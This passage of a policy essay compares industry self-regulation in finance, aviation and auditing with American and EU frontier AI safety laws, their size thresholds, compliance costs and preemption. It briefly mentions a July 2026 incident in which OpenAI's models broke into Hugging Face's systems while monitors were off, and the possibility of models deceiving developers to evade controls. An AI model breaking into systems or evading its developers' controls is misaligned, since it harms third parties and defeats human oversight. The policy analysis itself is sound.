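FINRA also missed two of the largest frauds of the 2000s. A committee of its board found that FINRA had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Its inspectors visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without uncovering his scheme. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud despite repeated, detailed complaints, so these failures do not show that an industry body is worse than a government one.

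Evidence on ordinary misconduct is also mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used FINRA's public register to study American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but many soon found work at another firm, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. FINRA had not kept repeat offenders out. But the economists could measure this only because FINRA publishes each adviser's record, which neither INPO nor the early chemical programme did for its members. An AI authority that published each developer's incidents and audit results would let customers and researchers judge the developers, even if the authority had other faults.

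### Boeing and delegated certification

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets aircraft safety standards and lets manufacturers do much of the work of showing that their designs comply. At Boeing, company employees carried out these checks on the agency's behalf. This arrangement is a closer parallel than FINRA to a plan in which AI laboratories test their own models under rules that someone else has approved.

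The FAA relies on delegation because it could not do the work alone. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that replacing the delegates would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers also know their aircraft far better than any inspector, and they can schedule checks around their programme instead of waiting for a government engineer. For decades the results seemed excellent, as fatal accidents on American airliners became extremely rare.

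Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the aeroplane's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing changed the software to let it move part of the tail about four times as far as in the original design. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of this change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

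Investigations found weaknesses at both Boeing and the FAA. About 45 FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 people at Boeing doing delegated work. In a 2016 internal survey that a House committee later published, 39% of the Boeing delegates who responded said they had felt undue pressure. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in fines and compensation.

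By then the FAA had lost expertise by delegating the work. Engineers learn to judge new designs by working on them, and an agency that only reviews summaries gradually loses the ability to notice what they leave out. The FAA's reputation also suffered. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, and European officials insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. CAISI could lose expertise and credibility in the same way if an industry authority with higher salaries took over the testing of frontier models and hired away its staff.

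#### What Congress changed

A law signed about three weeks before the first crash directed the FAA to make fuller use of delegation. Congress reversed course in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The new law requires the FAA to approve individual delegates at makers of large aeroplanes and to examine new safety-critical features before delegating work on them. It also requires manufacturers to disclose such features and makes it an offence for managers to interfere with a delegate's work.

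These rules cover other manufacturers with delegated powers besides Boeing, so firms that had hidden nothing from the FAA also had to adapt. But Congress kept the system of delegation. The FAA took back the final sign-off on each new MAX in 2019, but even after 346 deaths and a finding of deceit, it could not manage without Boeing's engineers for long. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of that work again.

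### When the industry's own system fails

Until 2002, large American accounting firms checked one another's work in a programme run by their professional association. Deloitte reviewed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave it a clean report, which Andersen released in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt. That summer, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ended the profession's control and gave a new board, overseen by the SEC, the power to inspect every firm that audits public companies.

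The Enron scandal involved one of the five largest accounting firms, but it also severely affected small firms that had nothing to do with it. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies between 2001 and 2008. Those that left had generally done poorer work than those that stayed, so investors may have gained from their departure.

Comparing the three industries suggests that the harshness of the response depends partly on whether the government can replace what failed. A new board could take over inspecting auditors within a couple of years and charge companies for the cost. Nobody could quickly replace thousands of Boeing engineers. After the Madoff and Stanford frauds, the SEC would have needed a much larger budget to do FINRA's work, and Congress left FINRA in place. With three cases, this is only a plausible pattern, and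 the accounting scandals also did much more damage to the stock market than either fraud.

A failed industry scheme could make a backlash worse. The failure discredits the obvious mild remedy, since legislators can hardly respond to a disaster by asking for the same voluntary standard again. It also embarrasses the officials who relied on the scheme, who may then be stricter to protect themselves. But an existing body gives legislators something to repair. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress amended the rules on delegation and did not have to invent a way of certifying aircraft while the public was angry. Romano expects the worst laws when legislators create new rules under those conditions.

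The AI authority's founders therefore have an incentive to make it the only place where people know how to test a frontier model, because it would then be much harder to abolish. Officials would also be less able to tell whether it was doing its job. This would protect firms from backlash without protecting the public from accidents. Small developers would have to accept whatever standard the authority set, because no agency would be competent to hear their appeal. If CAISI keeps its own testers, the government can check the authority's work and take it over after a serious failure, which gives the founders good reason to make the authority work.

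## How AI safety laws treat developers of different sizes

The main American AI safety laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and leave nearly all start-ups alone. The argument for a shared safety baseline claims that regulators treat firms more mildly if they follow one, and that small firms have as much to gain from it as large firms. The texts of these laws give limited support to the first claim and little to the second.

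### Thresholds and duties

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. The table compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act and with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives.

| Law | Who it covers | Duties on everyone covered | Heavier duties, and who has them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Revenue above $500m a year: publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
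| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | Same revenue test: safety framework, ownership filings | Signed, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, with incidents within 72 hours | Same revenue test: safety framework, yearly outside audit | Signed, in force from January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that train a model above 10^25 operations and offer it in the EU | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code | No higher tier | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
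| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers that train a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Two higher tiers, set by revenue and spending together | Introduced July 2026, later revised, not passed |

The three state laws are so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Illinois went furthest, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require a yearly independent audit. Its governor signed the law in early July, before anyone knew that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, so none of the three laws is backlash against that incident.

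Very few start-ups can afford to reach the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, so it leaves out nearly all of them. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching the threshold costs roughly $140 million. At the same prices, reaching the European threshold costs about $14 million, which many funded start-ups could afford, and low revenue does not exempt them.

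The original text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test. The new test removed developers with high spending but low revenue from the stricter tier. The final version also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

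Flat penalties burden small firms more than large ones. A $1 million fine is 5% of revenue for a company with $20 million in sales and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small frontier developer could owe more than it earns.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, has three tiers. The lowest has no revenue test. A developer enters the large tier if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, and hire an auditor each year to check that it followed the framework. The very large tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years. These developers must also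 hire a government-licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are good enough, not just on whether the developer followed its framework.

A developer has to pass both the revenue and spending tests to move to a higher tier. One that spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and need no audit, even though its models might be as dangerous as OpenAI's.

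#### Incident reports

The bill would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. Theft of model weights counts, as does loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. The July intrusion would probably have qualified, though the bill does not define loss of control. California's law is narrower. In Kodama and Chen's summary, it makes loss of control reportable only if someone is killed or injured, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the intrusion to California unless its models had also deceived the company to get around its controls.

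#### Suspending a model

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping someone build or use a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or by evading control.

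A provisional order could last 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Each violation could cost $10 million per day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

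Officials could suspend a model from any of the three tiers, but they might not hear of a danger in time. Only the licensed verifiers, who work with very large developers, would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors may have had June's export controls on Anthropic in mind. The gap in Fable's safeguards would probably not have met the bill's test. But an administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as espionage.

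#### Displacing state law

The federal proposal described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) would stop states from setting their own rules for AI developers on transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still protect children, regulate firms that only use AI, and enforce laws that apply to every business. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

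In this case, federal preemption would free a developer from three state laws but subject it to a federal law that, for the largest firms, is stricter than any of them.

### From the June draft to the July bill

The House received the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but the bill did not begin as backlash to that disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft seven weeks earlier. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists four other representatives who joined them in June, and the same six sponsored the July bill. Trahan's office had a summary that described the suspension power by 21 July, the day of the disclosure. The incident may have brought the bill attention and prompted late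 edits.

The draft was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The table compares the draft's rules for frontier developers with the bill's.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Above 10^26 operations and $50m in yearly revenue | Above 10^26 operations, any revenue |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
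| Failure of a safeguard | Reportable | Not reportable by itself |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Yes |
| Licensed verifier | For developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue | Only for the very large tier |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Preemption | State laws on model development, for three years | Three subjects, with no end date |

The July bill would give the Commerce Department earlier warnings and a new power to suspend models, and having no sales would no longer exempt a company from every duty. But the sponsors loosened other requirements. A developer with $1 billion in yearly revenue would need only an ordinary auditor, instead of the licensed verifier required by the draft. The draft would also have required Anthropic to report the gap in Fable's safeguards, but the bill probably would not.

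Preemption became narrower but permanent. Safety groups objected at once to the draft's version. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". The group's later assessment, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, repeats the objection to preemption and criticises the lack of a route for whistleblowers. That omission matters because employees are often the first to know about an incident their company has not reported.

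### Three invented firms

Suppose a leading laboratory earned $20 billion last year, and over three years earned $35 billion and spent $50 billion on AI. It would have every duty in the first table. Most of the work overlaps, because one framework and one set of tests could satisfy all five laws with some editing. The FRONTIER Act would add the licensed verifier and the risk of suspension.

A mid-sized developer has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over three years it spent $3 billion and earned $30 million, including $12 million last year. In all three states it must publish a report on the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or an audit. Under New York's original spending test it would almost certainly have counted as large. The June draft would have exempted it completely, while the July bill puts it in the lowest tier. Only the EU treats it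 much like the leading laboratory, and the developer could avoid that by staying out of the European market.

The federal bill would be considerably stricter than state law for a developer of this kind once its revenue over three years passed $50 million, an average of less than $17 million a year. The developer would then have 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor. State laws would not require a framework until it earned more than $500 million in a single year.

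A 12-person start-up that sells software for screening job applicants, built on the laboratory's model, is not a frontier developer anywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that New York's law does not cover companies that only build applications on other developers' models. In Europe, a firm that modifies a model takes on the duties of its developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

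The federal bill is less clear if the start-up downloads an open frontier model and modifies it. The bill's definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for both the original training run and later changes. The start-up would probably still be exempt, because a frontier developer must itself have used the required amount of computing power to train a model, but Congress could make this explicit.

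A suspension could hurt the start-up more than any duty the law places on it directly. If the Secretary suspended the laboratory's model, the start-up could lose its product for 45 days under a provisional order and another 90 under a final one. The laboratory, not the start-up, has the right to a hearing. A start-up that can switch between two suppliers would be less exposed to this risk. The Secretary could also limit an order to certain users or uses, which would spare many harmless products.

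In the worked example of one large firm and ten small ones, backlash cost each small firm $15 million. The laws in the table would cost this start-up almost nothing directly. Its main reason to help prevent an accident at another company is that it might lose its supplier or customers if one happened.

### What compliance might cost

Good estimates of the compliance work for frontier developers are scarce. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, used several language models to estimate the work that New York's original bill would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These wide ranges show how uncertain the figures are, and language models' guesses are much less reliable than a company's accounts.

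At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. The original bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, so even the higher figure is at most about 0.6% of a covered developer's computing spending. For the mid-sized developer above, the higher figure is nearly 5% of last year's revenue but only about 0.06% of an average year's spending. A legislator looking at revenue would see a small firm in need of relief, even though its spending suggests it can easily afford a compliance officer. Spending seems the better measure for a company whose investors are paying for a frontier model, because they can also pay for the paperwork.

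Outside audits would add to these costs, and nobody has much experience pricing them. Because so few qualified people are available, the first auditors may be able to charge a lot. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on whether there are enough licensed verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry.

Better-known cost estimates come from Europe, but they cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, not frontier models. They are relevant to the start-up that screens job applicants. A 2021 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies considered a high-risk system worth about €170,000. Based on that study, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. A company with no quality management system would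 also need to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to build one and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the same study to warn that a small business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied that many companies already have a quality management system and would not pay for it again. Both points can be right, since an established medical device maker might pay a few thousand euros for each product, while a start-up without such a system could pay up to €400,000 before its first sale.

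### Where a baseline brings legal protection

A company that signs the European Code of Practice gets an accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Under official guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, a company outside the Code must explain how its own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. This regulatory goodwill may be most useful to a mid-sized developer with few lawyers, but it does not protect a company from legal claims by people its model has injured.

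The FRONTIER Act has no safe harbour for developers. The closest provision lets the Secretary limit a suspension to models that lack particular safeguards. If developers had agreed on what counts as adequate monitoring of a dangerous model, an order could cover only models without it, and firms that had it could continue operating. Without a common standard, the Secretary would have to devise the criteria during an emergency.

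The bill would shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is probably necessary, because no small auditing firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But this shield would also remove one of the main reasons for an auditor to be thorough, and leave the department that licenses verifiers to discipline careless ones.

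#### Safe-harbour bills

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February and separate from SB 315, would give developers far more protection. A frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms caused by its model if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also meet the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

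The developer would then not be liable for ordinary carelessness. In the worked example, every firm joined the safe harbour even when the practices it required prevented no accidents, and a rule that rewards developers for publishing documents could have the same result. The bill would also protect only frontier developers. An injured person who could not sue the laboratory might instead sue the start-up that had built a product on its model.

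Two state laws suggest better designs. Texas's 2025 AI law gives companies a defence if they find a violation through their own testing or substantially follow the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is free to use. Ohio's 2018 data security law protects companies from some lawsuits over stolen data if they follow a recognised security standard, and its requirements depend on a company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. An AI safe harbour could similarly require incident reports and basic tests from a start-up, and live monitoring and outside audits from a leading laboratory.

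#### Negligence and custom

Where no statute gives protection, an injured person can usually sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Courts consider what others in the trade do but do not treat it as decisive. In 1928 two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable in 1932, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device.

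A developer that follows a shared baseline has good evidence of reasonable care, but it can still be found negligent if the baseline omits an obvious precaution. OpenAI could not safely have defended itself in July by showing that other laboratories also left monitors off during hacking tests. Obeying a safety statute is generally not a complete defence either.

Once most developers run a certain safety test, a developer that skips it takes on a new legal risk even if no law requires the test, because a jury can treat departure from common practice as evidence of carelessness. Courts generally do not lower the standard for small defendants, so start-ups face this risk too. This gives small firms a reason, independent of regulatory backlash, to adopt the shared baseline. That reason is weaker for a start-up with few assets to lose, although its investors and business customers may care about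 a lawsuit more than it does.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or its strongest firms, gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks said the company was to blame for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because it sold to tens of thousands of them.

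The texts mostly support Amodei on start-ups. A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would want expensive duties to cover everyone, and these laws do roughly the opposite. New York's amendment removed low-revenue challengers from the stricter tier and left the established laboratories in it. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive requirement for developers that have spent at least $10 billion. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* includes the argument that tying coverage to heavy spending lets smaller innovators avoid needless paperwork, and the Act's text supports this.

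Sacks's charge is stronger for mid-sized developers. Suppose a full audit costs $5 million. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on the audit, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.025%. Companies approaching the thresholds are the most likely to challenge OpenAI, Google and Anthropic within a few years, and they would take on the fixed compliance cost just as they began to compete seriously. Legislators could reduce this burden by phasing in duties as revenue grows. Illinois already charges large developers proportional fees to fund the administration of its law.

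Large developers can also influence what the rules require of all developers above the threshold. The Daily Herald reports that amendments to SB 315 addressed concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, a safety group and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. These are ordinary requests that would help any audited company.

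The FRONTIER Act could give some large developers a less visible way to shape the rules for their competitors. Each large developer would have to explain how its framework incorporates widely accepted industry practices. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic succeed in founding their standards authority, its standards could become accepted practices that their competitors must follow or justify not following. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so it could prevent this if it had the expertise to write its own standards. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, but the July bill authorises nothing comparable.

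### When an exempt firm has the accident

The exemptions that address Sacks's concerns leave smaller developers' accidents mostly to general law. An Illinois General Assembly text includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

A fixed computing threshold makes this more likely over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of hacking skill halves every year, a 2028 model trained with 10^26 operations could match a 2026 model that took 4 × 10^26. From then on, a developer could reach that level without meeting the threshold in any of the American laws. A company could reach it sooner by training on a stronger model's answers. The developer might be a start-up with no security staff, and it might publish the model for anyone to download.

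The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small developers that the law would not later expand to cover them. But the bill also requires officials to set thresholds that include developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, and they could not do this if dangerous models became cheaper to train. The European Commission has more freedom because it can apply the stricter duties to a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if the model's abilities justify it, and can exempt a model above that threshold that poses no such risk.

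The federal bill would make the gap harder to fill by preempting state laws. Its duties apply only above 10^26 operations, but it would stop states from imposing catastrophic-risk duties on companies of any size that build or train AI models. Suppose a small developer's model broke into a hospital's computers in Ohio. Federal law would not require the developer to report it, and Ohio could not pass a law requiring the next developer to report such a break-in. After a serious accident, only Congress could act, and it would do so under the conditions in which Romano expects legislators to write their worst laws.

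Congress could avoid much of this by preempting state law only for developers that have federal duties, and by letting officials lower the threshold as well as raise it. It could also require developers of all sizes to report serious incidents.
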